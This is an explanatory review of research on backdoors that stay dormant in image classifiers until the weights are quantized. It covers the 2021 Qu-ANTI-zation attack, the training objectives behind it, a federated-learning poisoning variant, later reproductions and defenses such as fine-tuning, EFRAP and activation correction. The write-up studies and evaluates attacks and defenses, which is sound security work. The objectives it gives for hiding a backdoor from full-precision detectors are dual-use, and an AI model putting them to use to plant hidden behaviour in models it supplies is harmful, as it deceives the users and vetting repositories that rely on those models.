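# Qu-ANTI-zation: backdoors that activate only after a model is quantized

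## How can rounding a model's weights change its behavior?

In *Qu-ANTI-zation*, Hong, Panaitescu and colleagues (2021) trained image classifiers that work normally until a user quantizes them, storing their weights in fewer bits. Depending on the attacker's aim, the quantized model loses nearly all its accuracy, mislabels one chosen picture, or mislabels any picture that contains a secret trigger pattern.

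A neural network multiplies its inputs by numbers called weights, and it can have millions or billions of them. Training usually produces weights as 32-bit floating-point numbers, called full precision. Quantization replaces each weight with a nearby value from a short list, which takes only 8 or even 4 bits to store. An 8-bit model takes up a quarter of the memory of a 32-bit one, and *Stealthy Backdoors as Compression Artifacts* (Tian, Suya and colleagues, 2021) cites a two- to threefold speedup on phone processors with little loss of accuracy. Quantization has spread well beyond phones, and *Quantization Blindspots* (Pandey and Ye, 2025) reports that real deployments "almost never serve full-precision models".

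### Rounding errors that cancel and rounding errors that add up

Suppose the weights in one layer lie between −0.7 and 0.7. A common 4-bit scheme uses the whole numbers from −7 to 7, so neighboring values lie 0.1 apart. That distance is the step size, s. A weight w becomes

s × round(w / s),

which turns every weight between 0.15 and 0.25 into 0.2. With 8 bits the whole numbers run from −127 to 127, and the step shrinks to about 0.0055. The difference between a weight and its quantized value is the rounding error. It is at most half a step, so 0.05 at 4 bits and a little under 0.003 at 8 bits.

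Rounding discards information. *Quantization Backdoors to Deep Learning Commercial Frameworks* (Ma, Qiu and colleagues, 2021) gives the example of 10.8 and 11.2, which both become 11. Many different full-precision models therefore round to the same quantized model, and they can behave differently from it.

Small rounding changes can add up, as in a toy neuron that fires if the sum of its weighted inputs is above 0.5. It has three weights of 0.16, and each input is 1, so the sum is 0.48 and the neuron does not fire. Rounding to 4 bits changes each weight by only 0.04, to 0.2, but the sum rises to 0.6 and the neuron fires. At 8 bits it still does not fire, because rounding changes each weight by at most 0.0002.

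The toy neuron changes because all three rounding errors are in the same direction. In an ordinary model, rounding raises about as many weights as it lowers, so most of the change cancels. If the step size is s and the errors are independent and spread evenly over half a step in either direction, their sum over n weights is typically about s√(n/12). If the errors are all in the same direction and as large as rounding allows, the sum is ns/2. For 300 weights at 8 bits, with inputs of 1, the sum is about 0.03 in the ordinary case and 0.83 when the errors are all in the same direction.

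Moving a total from 0.48 past 0.5 at 8 bits therefore takes at least eight weights whose rounding errors all raise the total, each by a little under 0.003. Eight is a small share of the hundreds or thousands of inputs that a neuron in an image classifier can have. Rounding to the nearest value follows a fixed, public rule, so whoever trains the model can compute each error in advance.

### Backdoors and quantization-aware training

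A backdoor is hidden behavior that somebody has planted in a model. In an image classifier, it normally depends on a trigger, such as a small white square in a corner of the picture. The model labels pictures about as well as any other model would unless the square is present, in which case it gives the label the attacker chose. The classic way to plant a backdoor, from the 2017 paper *BadNets*, is to add the square to some of the training pictures and change their labels to the one the attacker chose.

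Researchers evaluate a backdoored model by its clean accuracy, which is its accuracy on ordinary test pictures, and its attack success rate, which is the share of test inputs on which the attacker's intended behavior appears. An ordinary backdoor is already active at full precision, and most detectors are run on the full-precision model. Neural Cleanse, a well-known detector, searches for the smallest patch that would push pictures into each class and flags the model if one class needs a suspiciously small patch. A quantization-conditioned backdoor appears only after quantization, so a search of the released full-precision model can miss it.

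The 2021 attack adapts quantization-aware training, which is normally used for the opposite purpose, to make a model perform well after its weights are rounded. During training, this technique rounds a copy of the weights, measures the copy's errors, and adjusts the full-precision weights to reduce them. The adjustments depend on slopes, which measure how much a small change to each weight would change the error. Rounding makes these slopes zero almost everywhere, because changing a weight from 0.18 to 0.19, for example, has no effect if both values round to 0.2. The usual remedy, the straight-through estimator, includes the rounding when computing the model's output but ignores it when computing the slopes.

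Simulating the rounding during training lets the trainer shape the full-precision model and its rounded copy at the same time. Normally the trainer wants both to be accurate. Hong and colleagues used the same method but trained the rounded copy to misbehave.

### Who supplies the model and who checks it

In the threat model of Hong and colleagues, the attacker knows the task, the data and the network's design, and supplies a trained model. A user downloads the model and quantizes it with standard tools, without training it further. The attacker never accesses the user's computer or software.

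Tian and colleagues consider two parties on the user's side, a model repository and a developer. The repository tests the full-precision model with the best available backdoor detectors and publishes it. The developer relies on that test, quantizes the model, and checks only that it is still accurate. The researchers acknowledge that such vetting was not common in 2021 but say they expect it to become relevant.

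The attack depends on people checking the model before quantization and not after. Ma and colleagues give several reasons why they would. Detectors are designed for floating-point models. Some also need internal values that are hard to extract from the files produced by TensorFlow Lite, Google's toolkit for phones and small devices. And one full-precision model can have many quantized versions, each of which would need its own test. Better software could remove the format problem, but not the need to test every version. Ma and colleagues also assume a user who is too inexpert to examine a quantized model yet can run state-of-the-art detectors on the original, which is slightly odd. Tian and colleagues describe a repository that does the testing, which seems more plausible.

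The attacker also has to guess how the user will quantize the model. *Quantization as a Malicious Task* (Yang, Tsai and Yu, 2026) assumes that the attacker targets common schemes, such as rounding to the nearest value at 8 or 4 bits, and cannot adapt after releasing the model. *Rounding-Guided Backdoor Injection in Deep Learning Model Quantization* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) studies a different attacker, who tampers with the rounding code in the quantization tool instead of the training.

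### Does the gap arise without special training?

Quantization changes every model a little, so Hong and colleagues first measured how large the change is without their method. They used AlexNet, an early and fairly simple image classifier, and CIFAR-10, a standard set of 60,000 tiny pictures in ten classes. In one test, repeated 40 times, they added random noise to the weights with the same mean and spread as the changes made by their accuracy-destroying attack. Quantization then lowered the models' accuracy by 0 to 13 percentage points according to the chart's caption, or by at most 10 according to the main text.

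The other test used 40 AlexNets with ordinary backdoors. Quantization changed the attack success rate by 7 to 12 percentage points, with an average of about 9.6. Differences in behavior varied more at 4 bits than at 6 or 8.

"Small differences" fairly describes those 80 runs, but not every result in the paper. In an appendix table, the success rate of an ordinary AlexNet backdoor falls from 98.5% at full precision to 12.2% at 4 bits. On ResNet18, an 18-layer classifier, it falls from 98.3% to 34.9%. So coarse rounding can greatly weaken an ordinary backdoor, whereas the attacker needs rounding to activate it.

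Making a model fragile is also not enough to make its accuracy drop sharply at 8 bits. Hong and colleagues trained an AlexNet to be unusually sensitive to changes in its weights, but its accuracy barely changed, from 82.6% at full precision to 82.4% at 8 bits. It collapsed only at 4 bits, to 26.1%, compared with 72.9% for an untouched AlexNet. Their actual attack reduced accuracy to 22.3% at 8 bits.

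A bound from Evans and Tanner (2026), in *Theory of Minimal Weight Perturbations in Deep Networks*, helps to explain this. Three quantities enter it:

- γ, the margin: the model's score for the correct class minus its score for the runner-up.
- L, a limit on how far the scores can move per unit of change in the weights.
- ‖Δθ‖, the overall size of the weight change: the square root of the sum of the squared changes.

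A weight change can flip a prediction only if

γ ≤ √2 · L · ‖Δθ‖.

For one picture and one ResNet18, Evans and Tanner measured a margin of 2.55 and estimated L at about 564. On those figures, no weight change smaller than about 0.003 can flip the label. They tested this by pruning, which sets a share of the weights to zero. Pruning 10% of the weights stayed below the threshold and did not change the label. The label flipped only at 17%, so crossing the threshold makes a flip possible but not certain.

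Rounding changes the weights by far more than that threshold. A ResNet18 has roughly 11 million weights. With the toy layer's 8-bit step of 0.0055, their ordinary rounding errors would have an overall size of about 5, more than a thousand times the minimum. Real steps vary from layer to layer and may be several times smaller, but the errors would still be far above the threshold. Yet the unmodified ResNet18 of Hong and colleagues scored 93.6% on CIFAR-10 both at full precision and at 8 bits. Because the errors are so large, their direction is a better explanation than their size for why an ordinary model is unharmed. Most ways of moving the weights barely affect the output, and errors that nobody has arranged rarely line up with one that does.

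*Nearest is Not Dearest* (Li, Cai and colleagues, 2024) tested more directly whether the rounding errors carry the planted behavior. In ResNet-18 models with quantization-conditioned backdoors, the researchers reversed the rounding for some neurons, so weights that would have been rounded up were rounded down, and vice versa. Reversing the 10% of neurons with the largest errors could bring the attack success rate close to zero, while choosing neurons with small errors worked less well. The test covered three independently trained models and one type of attack, and at 4 bits the results fluctuated and clean accuracy could drop sharply. Reversal leaves each affected weight farther from its original value than nearest rounding would, so the loss of the backdoor is hard to reconcile with the idea that rounding does harm simply by moving weights too far.

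Yang and colleagues also argue that the shift in behavior has a structure. When they moved the weights incrementally from their full-precision values to their rounded ones, the behavior changed gradually from benign to malicious. We learn less from this result, because the model behaves differently at the two endpoints and so its behavior had to change somewhere between them.

### Precursors and the other studies of 2021

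Before *Qu-ANTI-zation*, researchers knew that an attacker could ruin a network by altering a few of its weights. RowHammer, a hardware fault described in 2014, lets a program flip bits in memory by repeatedly accessing neighboring cells. A 2019 study examined how such flipped bits can wreck a network's accuracy, and a 2020 study showed that small changes to the weights can insert a backdoor. An attacker who relies on memory faults has to reach the victim's hardware, but with quantization, the user makes the damaging change without knowing it.

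Tian and colleagues point to a similar trick with pictures, in which an image of a herd of sheep becomes an image of a wolf when software shrinks it to the size a classifier expects.

Four groups published on quantization and hidden behavior in 2021, and more than one claimed to be first. Tian and colleagues released a preprint in April, claiming to be the first to use compression to hide a backdoor. Ma and colleagues followed in August with a narrower claim to be first, limited to TensorFlow Lite. Pan and colleagues also wrote "for the first time" in *Understanding the Threats of Trojaned Quantized Neural Network in Model Supply Chains* (2021), whose abstract went online on September 16. *Qu-ANTI-zation* appeared at NeurIPS in December, but its reference list cites web pages accessed on May 26, so the work was under way by then. Based on the public dates, Tian and colleagues were first,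 and Li and colleagues credit them with being first.

Tian and colleagues attacked both pruning and 8-bit quantization in PyTorch, a widely used machine-learning framework. Users' tools also round the values that pass between layers, but the rounding steps for those values depend on sample pictures that the attacker cannot choose, so the quantization attack exploited only the rounding of the weights. On CIFAR-10, the backdoor in the quantized model worked on 99.7% of pictures containing the trigger for VGG-16, a standard image classifier. For ResNet-18 the average was 80%, with a standard deviation of 37 percentage points across repeated trainings, so some attempts must have largely failed.

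Ma and colleagues trained in two stages instead of one and report success rates close to 100%, with little variation, on both TensorFlow Lite and PyTorch's mobile toolkit. They told Google's TensorFlow Lite team about the attack, and the team confirmed that adjusting the toolkit would not solve the problem because it comes from post-training quantization in general. Pan and colleagues were more concerned with networks that people download already quantized. An attack through such a network is harder to trace to the supplier if the backdoor is inactive in the full-precision original.

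All three of those studies deal with backdoors that need a trigger. Hong and colleagues added attacks that work without a trigger, in which quantization alone ruins the model's accuracy or changes its answer on a picture chosen beforehand.

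## What did the 2021 attack do to image classifiers?

Each attack in *Qu-ANTI-zation* starts with an ordinary, accurate classifier, which Hong and colleagues trained further. They always trained it to stay accurate at full precision, but how they trained it to behave under simulated quantization differed from attack to attack.

### The training objective

Training adjusts the weights to make a single number, the objective, as small as possible. The building block here is cross-entropy, an error measure equal to the negative logarithm of the probability that the network gives to a label. The error is 0 if the network is certain of the label. It is about 2.3 if the network gives the label a probability of one in ten, as in a blind guess on CIFAR-10. Let E(f, x, y) be the error of the full-precision network f on picture x with label y, and E(f_b, x, y) the error of its copy rounded to b bits.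 The general objective is

E(f, x, y) + λ · Σ_b [α · E(f, x_t, y_t) − β · E(f_b, x_t, y_t)].

The first term is the ordinary training loss, which shrinks as the full-precision network classifies more of its pictures correctly. The first term in the brackets does the same for the target pictures x_t, on which the attacker wants the full-precision and quantized versions to differ. The last term has a minus sign, so the objective also shrinks as the quantized copy gets worse on those pictures. The sum runs over several bit widths because the attacker does not know which one the user will choose. λ, α and β are constants that set how much each term counts.

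As written, the formula only pushes the quantized copy away from a label and never toward another one. Hong and colleagues therefore replaced the part after the first term to suit each goal:

- **General collapse:** λ · Σ_b (c − E(f_b, x, y))², over all training pictures. This is smallest when the copy's error equals c, a fixed high level.
- **One class:** the same expression, but only over pictures of the class under attack.
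- **One picture:** λ · Σ_b E(f_b, x_t, y_t), where x_t is the chosen picture and y_t is the wrong label that the attacker wants for it.
- **Backdoor:** λ · Σ_b [α · E(f, x_t, y) + β · E(f_b, x_t, y_t)], where x_t is a picture with the trigger. The full-precision network learns to give its true label y, and the copy learns to give the attacker's label y_t.

The squared term in the collapse attack's loss probably keeps the training under control. Cross-entropy has no upper limit, so if the loss simply subtracted the quantized copy's cross-entropy, training could keep making the copy worse forever and harm the full-precision network.

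The formulas for the single-picture attack and the backdoor attack have no term that rewards the quantized copy for labeling ordinary pictures correctly. The copy is usually still accurate because it differs from an accurate network only by rounding, but the formulas don't guarantee this.

### Collapse, one class and one picture

Hong and colleagues attacked the networks AlexNet, VGG16, ResNet18 and MobileNetV2, a compact design for phones. They used two datasets, CIFAR-10 and the harder Tiny ImageNet, which has 200 classes. The untouched networks label only 41% to 58% of Tiny ImageNet pictures correctly. They tested at full precision and at 8 to 4 bits. The table gives their CIFAR-10 results in percent, as full precision → 8 bits → 4 bits.

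| Attack and measure | AlexNet | VGG16 | ResNet18 | MobileNetV2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No attack: overall accuracy | 83.2 → 83.2 → 72.9 | 84.5 → 84.7 → 71.0 | 93.6 → 93.6 → 84.7 | 92.6 → 92.5 → 66.8 |
| Collapse: overall accuracy | 81.2 → 22.3 → 32.7 | 82.5 → 19.4 → 17.5 | 93.2 → 10.0 → 10.0 | 92.0 → 10.0 → 10.0 |
| One class: accuracy on that class | 96.5 → 0.0 → 0.5 | 91.9 → 9.4 → 3.4 | 98.9 → 0.0 → 0.0 | 95.6 → 0.0 → 0.0 |
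| One picture: share given the attacker's label | – | 0 → 100 → 100 | 20 → 90 → 100 | 0 → 10 → 100 |
| Backdoor: attack success rate | 9.6 → 95.9 → 94.2 | 29.3 → 30.8 → 96.2 | 11.3 → 99.2 → 100 | 9.2 → 96.6 → 99.9 |

The collapse attack worked on every network at 8 bits. The accuracy of ResNet18 and MobileNetV2 fell to exactly 10.0%, the score of a classifier that gives every picture the same label. On Tiny ImageNet, 8-bit accuracy fell to between 0.6% and 8.9%; random guessing would give 0.5%.

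At 4 bits, the attack's effect is harder to separate from the damage that quantization does to clean models. Hong and colleagues write that clean models lose at most 20 points of accuracy, but their figures for a clean MobileNetV2 show losses of 26 points on CIFAR-10 and 40 on Tiny ImageNet. On Tiny ImageNet, the clean network falls to 2.0% and the attacked one to 1.6%, so the attack added almost no damage.

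A user who runs any accuracy test on the quantized model will also notice a general collapse, though they may blame the quantization tool. Hong and colleagues tried the narrower attacks because a general collapse is so easy to detect.

At 8 bits, attacking one class barely changed accuracy on the others. ResNet18's accuracy on the target class fell from 98.9% to 0.0%, while its accuracy on the other nine went from 91.8% to 92.4%. Because the target was one of CIFAR-10's ten classes, overall accuracy still dropped from 92.5% to 83.2%. At 4 bits, the attack also harmed the other nine classes. ResNet18 scored only 12.1% on them, compared with 83.6% for a network that had not been attacked.

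Tiny ImageNet has 200 classes, so one class makes up only half a percent of the total and its loss would be much harder to spot. But the attack was less reliable on this dataset. Quantizing VGG16 to 8 bits cut its accuracy on the target class from 92% to 12%, with little effect on the other classes. AlexNet's accuracy on the target class fell from 98% to 0%, but its accuracy on the other classes also dropped, from 39.3% to 27.1%. ResNet18 and MobileNetV2 stayed at 36% and 58% on the target class after 8-bit quantization.

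In those two failures, the training also harmed the full-precision model, which it was supposed to leave alone. The untouched ResNet18 and MobileNetV2 scored 74% and 70% on the same class at full precision. Hong and colleagues write that clean and altered models behave the same at full precision in all these attacks, but that is not true of these two. Tiny ImageNet has only 50 validation pictures per class, so one picture changes the score by two percentage points, but ResNet18's drop from 74% to 36% amounts to 19 pictures.

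To test the attack on a single picture, Qu-ANTI-zation used ten pictures from ten classes, gave each a random wrong label and ran a separate attack for each. When it worked, this attack was the least visible. On VGG16, all ten pictures received the attacker's label at 8 bits, and overall accuracy stayed at 85.6%. On ResNet18, nine of the ten received it, although two already had the wrong label at full precision.

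On MobileNetV2 the attack failed at 8 bits, where one target picture in ten received the attacker's label, compared with two in ten on an untouched network. At 4 bits all ten attacks succeeded on all three networks, but ResNet18's overall accuracy fell to 10.9%. A network that gave every picture the attacker's label would also score 100% on the target picture and about 10% overall, so ResNet18's result may be just another general collapse. The missing term for ordinary pictures may have caused this, though VGG16 still had 69.4% accuracy at 4 bits, against 70.1% for the untouched network.

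### The backdoor

At full precision, the trigger had no effect on three of the four networks. Its success rate was about 10%, which is the share of CIFAR-10 pictures that already belong to the attacker's class. At 8 bits, the rate in those three networks rose to between 95.9% and 99.2%. Accuracy on clean pictures stayed high. ResNet18's fell from 93.3% at full precision to 91.4% at 8 bits and 88.6% at 4 bits, still above the 84.7% of an unattacked ResNet18 at 4 bits.

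VGG16 was the exception, because quantizing it to 8 bits did not activate the backdoor. The attack's success rate was already 29.3% at full precision, so the model was not entirely clean before quantization. The rate was 30.8% at 8 bits and jumped to 96.2% only at 4 bits. Hong and colleagues' text summarizes the CIFAR-10 results with the 4-bit range, so the 8-bit failure appears only in the table.

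On Tiny ImageNet, all four networks gave the attacker's label to at least 94.2% of triggered pictures at 8 bits. VGG16 went from 0.4% at full precision to 99.4%. This time ResNet18 was the network whose backdoor was partly active before quantization. At full precision it gave the attacker's label to 22.1% of triggered pictures, when the normal rate would be 0.5%.

Most of the outright failures are at 8 bits, which is consistent with rounding errors being smaller at 8 bits than at 4. When Hong and colleagues gave less weight to the quantized copy's backdoor term in the training loss, the attack's success rate on ResNet18 fell as low as 85.9% at 8 bits but stayed at 100% at 4 bits.

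### Why fragility is not enough

The unusually sensitive AlexNet barely lost accuracy at 8 bits. Hong and colleagues also trained an AlexNet to be less confident, so that small changes might alter its answers. This second model's accuracy stayed at 84.3% down to 6 bits and was still 58.7% at 4 bits.

They made the sensitive AlexNet by raising the trace of the Hessian. The Hessian, H, records how sharply the error curves as the weights change, and its trace adds up the curvature over all the weights. For ordinary, independent rounding errors and a step size of s, the average rise in the network's error is roughly

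s² · trace(H) / 24.

Each bit removed roughly doubles the quantization step, which quadruples the damage. The measured accuracy losses loosely follow that pattern: 0.2 points at 8 bits, 0.4 at 7, 2.7 at 6, 16.7 at 5 and 56.5 at 4. A high Hessian trace makes a network vulnerable to random errors, but at 8 bits those errors are too small to do much damage.

Under the collapse attack, AlexNet's accuracy was lowest at 8 bits and about ten points higher at 4 bits, although rounding errors are some 18 times larger at 4 bits. That makes sense if the training arranged the direction of the errors at particular bit widths. The attack raised the trace about 16-fold on VGG16 and 100-fold on ResNet18, but only from about 1,100 to 1,600 on AlexNet, so an attacked network can be fragile as well but doesn't have to be.

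### Malicious participants in shared training

So far the attacker has supplied the whole model. Hong and colleagues also tested a weaker attacker in federated learning, in which many participants train one model together, each using private data and sending only weight updates to a central server. The server combines the updates in a way that prevents it from inspecting any single one, which protects privacy but also hides a malicious update.

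Qu-ANTI-zation simulated 100 participants training an AlexNet on CIFAR-10, each with 500 pictures, and made five of them malicious. The server picked ten participants at random in each round, so about 42% of rounds included at least one attacker. The five behaved normally for about 2,000 rounds, until the model was reasonably accurate, then began sending updates based on the attack objectives.

After 350 more rounds, the collapse attack had lowered the shared model's 4-bit accuracy from 44% to 26%. In a separate run, the backdoor's success rate in the quantized model rose from 20% to 81%. At full precision, accuracy stayed above 78% and the backdoor's success rate stayed below 20%.

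The backdoor result is the more worrying of the two. Even before any attack, the model's score fell from 78% at full precision to 44% at 4 bits, so few users would have deployed it at 4 bits.

### Have others reproduced the results?

Except for the single-picture attack, Hong and colleagues report one figure per network for each of these attacks and don't show how much it varies between runs. Evans and Tanner (2026) repeated the backdoor experiment on the same four networks and both sets of pictures. They planned to run everything five times and report averages and standard deviations. They reused the original quantization code, so the test is not fully independent. They also changed the objective slightly by adding a term that rewards the quantized copy for labeling ordinary pictures correctly.

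On CIFAR-10, 8-bit quantization raised the backdoor's success rate from 14.8% to 91.8% for AlexNet, from 11.0% to 85.7% for MobileNetV2 and from 24.4% to 99.6% for ResNet18. On Tiny ImageNet, it raised the rate for the same three networks from about 1% to between 96.8% and 99.1%.

The backdoor again failed at 8 bits in VGG16 on CIFAR-10, more clearly than in 2021. The trigger's success rate was 12.78% at full precision, 12.80% at 8 bits and 90.3% at 4 bits. Why this combination fails is unexplained. Evans and Tanner suggest that networks may learn the trigger better on Tiny ImageNet because it has about twice as many training pictures. That seems unlikely to be the reason, because their VGG16 with an ordinary backdoor learned the trigger on CIFAR-10 with a success rate of 96.8%. VGG16 isn't immune to 8-bit attacks either, since the collapse, one-class and single-picture attacks all worked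 on it in 2021.

The attack's success rate on VGG16 with Tiny ImageNet varied widely between runs, averaging 73.4% at 8 bits with a standard deviation of 47.5 points. These figures probably come from four runs, because five percentages can't have that average and spread, while four can if three runs worked and one failed almost completely.

Yang and colleagues reran the attack in 2026 to test their defense, averaging results over at least three runs. Without a defense, the success rate at 8 bits on CIFAR-10 was 98.2% for ResNet-18, 96.6% for VGG13 and 96.7% for MobileNetV2. On Tiny ImageNet, it was 99.7% for ResNet-18 and 97.5% for MobileNetV2. They left out VGG13 on Tiny ImageNet because the attack training never produced a network with reasonable clean accuracy. MobileNetV2 was also barely usable at 4 bits, with a clean accuracy of 67.9% on CIFAR-10 and 18.6% on Tiny ImageNet, though MobileNetV2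 networks that haven't been attacked also do badly at 4 bits. Their results cover only the quantized networks, so they confirm that the backdoor is active after quantization but not that it was dormant before.

Ma and colleagues doubt the method of training both behaviors at once. When they tried it with ResNet18 on CIFAR-10, they could not get it to work reliably. The 8-bit copy's clean accuracy and attack success rate swung so widely during training that they found no good point to stop. They attribute this to conflicting loss terms, since the full-precision and 8-bit versions share nearly the same weights but have to give different answers to the same triggered image. They therefore trained in two stages, first planting an ordinary backdoor and then removing it from the full-precision version only.

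They extend this criticism to Hong and colleagues, pointing to the weak VGG16 result at 8 bits and the 29% success rate that remained at full precision. Both points are fair, but neither measures instability. The only spread they cite between repeated runs, 27.8 points around an average of 88.4%, is for the attack by Tian and colleagues. They infer that the 2021 attack probably varies as much, because its objective is similar.

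Evans and Tanner's repeated runs are better evidence, and they mostly count against the objection. Their objective has the same four terms as the one Ma and colleagues gave up on, with different weights. At 8 bits, the standard deviation of the success rate was below 2 points in seven of the eight combinations of network and dataset, including the one where the attack consistently failed. Training both behaviors at once can therefore be stable, though this may depend on how the terms are balanced or which quantization scheme the training simulates. The eighth combination, VGG16 on Tiny ImageNet, behaved much as Ma and colleagues would predict. ResNet18 on CIFAR-10 also varied at full precision, where its unwanted success rate of 24.4% had a standard deviation of 11 points, so some of those models hid the backdoor much better than others.

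## Which defenses work on image classifiers?

### Quantizing the model differently

The attacker arranges the rounding errors for particular quantization schemes, so an obvious defense is to use a different scheme. Layer-wise quantization uses one step size for all the weights in a layer, while channel-wise quantization uses a separate step size for each filter (a group of weights that responds to one visual pattern). Switching from layer-wise to channel-wise therefore changes most weights' rounding errors. In Hong and colleagues' tests of the collapse attack, a ResNet18 attacked for layer-wise quantization still had 93.2% accuracy on CIFAR-10 after 8-bit channel-wise quantization, compared with 10.0% after layer-wise quantization. AlexNet and VGG16 also kept nearly all their accuracy under channel-wise quantization.

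This protection is incomplete. MobileNetV2's accuracy fell to 10.0% under both schemes, and at 4 bits the other three networks fell to between 13% and 30% under channel-wise quantization. The attacker can also prepare for channel-wise quantization, which is the default in PyTorch and TensorFlow according to Hong and colleagues. At 8 bits, the accuracy of all four networks attacked this way collapsed under both schemes. The attack transferred less consistently at other bit widths. With layer-wise quantization, the ResNet18 kept 78.7% accuracy at 7 bits and 51.6% at 4 bits.

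Hong and colleagues also tried three schemes that engineers developed to limit the damage from rounding:

- **OCS** (outlier channel splitting) copies the channels that contain unusually large weights and halves their values. This narrows the range of weights and so shrinks the step.
- **ACIQ** calculates a cutoff and clips values beyond it.
- **OMSE** chooses the step size that gives the smallest squared error.

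OCS, ACIQ and OMSE all failed to protect ResNet18 from the collapse attack in the paper's main table, where 8-bit accuracy was between 10.0% and 11.2%. The backdoor's success rate at 8 bits was 99.7% with OCS, 99.4% with ACIQ and 25.0% with OMSE. The OMSE rate was 88% when the values that pass between layers were not also clipped.

The appendix gives nearly the reverse for the same network and pictures, with success rates of 12.0% with ACIQ and 97.7% with OMSE. The main table is the same in the published NeurIPS version. The two tables may describe different trained models, since the success rates at full precision also differ slightly (12.8% and 11.3%). Some of the appendix's OMSE figures may also be accuracies entered by mistake, because six of the eight success rates at 8 bits are within about a point of the same networks' clean accuracy, though the 97.7% is not one of those six.

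Li and colleagues later tested all three schemes against the same attack on ResNet-18 and CIFAR-10. At 8 bits, the backdoor succeeded on 99.1% of triggered pictures with OCS, 97.9% with ACIQ and 94.0% with OMSE. For each of the two disputed schemes, the new rate is close to the higher of the two 2021 figures, so a user shouldn't rely on any of the three. On Tiny ImageNet, OMSE reduced the rate to 23.0% at 8 bits, but at 4 bits it was 85.1%.

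Hong and colleagues are also inconsistent about Hessian-based quantization, which uses the curvature of the error to limit the harm from rounding. In the introduction to the published version, they write that this method "provides some resilience", but they conclude from their results that it provides none against the collapse attack. The attacked ResNet scored 9% at 4 bits, where the method normally gives about 93%. This measured result deserves more weight than the introduction. They report no test of the method against the backdoor.

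### Noise, fine-tuning and a new last layer

Small random changes to the weights might disrupt the attack if it needs precisely arranged rounding errors. Hong and colleagues added noise as large as the changes made by quantization and averaged ten runs. The ResNet18 with the collapse attack recovered to 92.0% accuracy at 8 bits, but only to 13.1% at 4 bits. The backdoor still had a success rate of 97.8% at 8 bits and 98.5% at 4 bits.

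Yang and colleagues tried three amounts of noise against the same backdoor and reported the best compromise for each model. At 8 bits, the backdoor's success rate fell to 4.9% for ResNet-18 on Tiny ImageNet, but only to 46.9% for VGG13 on CIFAR-10. A defender who can't measure the success rate would not know how much noise to use.

Fine-tuning worked much better. When Hong and colleagues fine-tuned the whole ResNet18 on a small part of the training data, 8-bit accuracy returned to 93.4% and the backdoor's success rate fell to 11.0%, about chance level. They suggest that the attack leaves the model in an unstable region and that further training moves it out. They also argue that retraining is of limited use, because anyone with enough data and computing power could train a low-bit model from scratch. That is a fair objection to full retraining, but their test used only a small part of the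 data.

Li and colleagues confirmed the result using 5% of the data, correctly labeled. Fine-tuning reduced the backdoor's success rate on CIFAR-10 to 3.1% at 8 bits and 4.0% at 4 bits. Surprisingly, fine-pruning, which removes rarely active neurons and then fine-tunes the network on the same amount of data, left the rate at 99.1% at 8 bits. Fine-tuning also failed against the two-stage attack of Ma and colleagues, whose success rate stayed at 99.0%. Fine-tuning therefore works well against the 2021 attack, but not against quantization-conditioned backdoors in general.

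Many users adapt a model to a new task by retraining only its last layer, but this did not remove the collapse attack. Hong and colleagues took attacked ResNets trained on Tiny ImageNet and trained a new last layer for CIFAR-10. With the collapse attack, the adapted model scored about 74% at full precision and 20% to 24% after quantization. A model adapted from a clean ResNet still scored 71% at 4 bits.

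The backdoor survived, but the adapted model labeled 70% of triggered pictures as birds, which was not the class the attacker had chosen. The attacker can therefore still disrupt the adapted model, but no longer controls which wrong label it gives.

### Looking for signs of an attack

A defender could also try to detect and reject attacked models. Hong and colleagues examined three possible signs of an attack, but none revealed the backdoor.

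The first was the Hessian trace, which the backdoor did not change consistently. The average trace stayed at about 1,100 on AlexNet, fell from about 6,900 to 3,400 on VGG16, and rose from 124 to 907 on ResNet18, with a standard deviation of 961. A clean VGG16 also has a higher trace than a backdoored network of any of the four types, so no single threshold would separate clean networks from backdoored ones.

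Qu-ANTI-zation compared the distribution of weights in clean and attacked ResNets and found the same mean, spread and extremes. This is unsurprising because the attack can work through tiny changes to many weights. The distribution shows how many weights have each value, but not whether their rounding errors add up.

Qu-ANTI-zation also plotted the network's activations (the values it computes from a picture) just before the last layer. After quantization, the clusters for different classes merged under the collapse attack, but nothing visibly changed under the backdoor or single-picture attack. The plots used 2,000 pictures from the ordinary test set, which don't contain the trigger, so a backdoor should barely affect them.

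Hong and colleagues did not run established detectors such as Neural Cleanse on their quantized models. Pandey and Ye ran five detectors on quantized models in December 2025, but those models had ordinary backdoors that were already active at full precision. They used ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 and on GTSRB, a dataset of German traffic signs. None of the five detected the backdoor at 8 bits, although it still worked on more than 99% of triggered images.

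Four of the five defenses had also missed the backdoor at full precision, so the finding depends on Neural Cleanse alone. It detected the backdoor in both full-precision models but in neither 8-bit model. At 4 bits, it detected the backdoor in the traffic-sign model but not in the CIFAR-10 model, whose accuracy had dropped from 90.8% to 52.7%.

Neural Cleanse uses gradients to search for patches. On the 8-bit CIFAR-10 model, it returned patches of exactly the same size for every class. Pandey and Ye attribute this to the quantized model's distorted error surface. A simpler explanation is that the search had no usable gradients. Their 4-bit models were simulations that still computed in full precision, which would explain why the detector could work at 4 bits but not at 8. If missing gradients were the cause, running the detector on a full-precision simulation of the 8-bit model might solve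 much of the problem.

Pandey and Ye advise users to run detectors before quantization and to watch for changes in behavior afterward. Running detectors beforehand makes sense for ordinary backdoors, but a quantization-conditioned backdoor is dormant until the model is quantized, so watching for changes afterward is more relevant here.

### Defenses designed for these backdoors

Li and colleagues built their defense, EFRAP, on the finding that the weights with the largest rounding errors contribute most to the backdoor. EFRAP therefore rounds some weights away from the nearest value. It balances two aims. One is to reverse the usual rounding, especially where the error is large. The other is to keep each layer's output on sample pictures close to the original, by making this quantity small:

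‖Wx − Q(W)x‖²

Here x is the layer's input, W its full-precision weights and Q(W) its rounded weights.

The earlier toy neuron shows how this can help. Rounding its three weights of 0.16 up to 0.2 pushed the sum past the firing threshold of 0.5. Rounding one of them down to 0.1 instead brings the sum to exactly 0.5, so the neuron stays off. That is the closest the 4-bit values can get to the original sum of 0.48. Rounding that weight down adds little error, because 0.16 is almost midway between 0.1 and 0.2.

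At 4 bits, reversing the rounding alone cut the two-stage attack's success rate from 96.7% to 5.7%, but it also cut clean accuracy from 81.3% to 51.5%. Adding the second aim raised accuracy to 84.4% and lowered the success rate to 1.7%. The researchers' tests of the separate components don't include the second aim alone, so it is unclear how much reversing the rounding adds.

Li, Cai and colleagues (2024), in *Purifying Quantization-conditioned Backdoors via Layer-wise Activation Correction with Distribution Approximation*, found that quantization shifts the activations of backdoor-related neurons even on ordinary pictures, and more strongly on triggered ones. Their defense, layer-wise activation correction (LAC), adjusts the quantized model layer by layer until its activations match those of the full-precision model. It also uses statistics stored in the full-precision model to estimate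 the activations that triggered pictures would produce.

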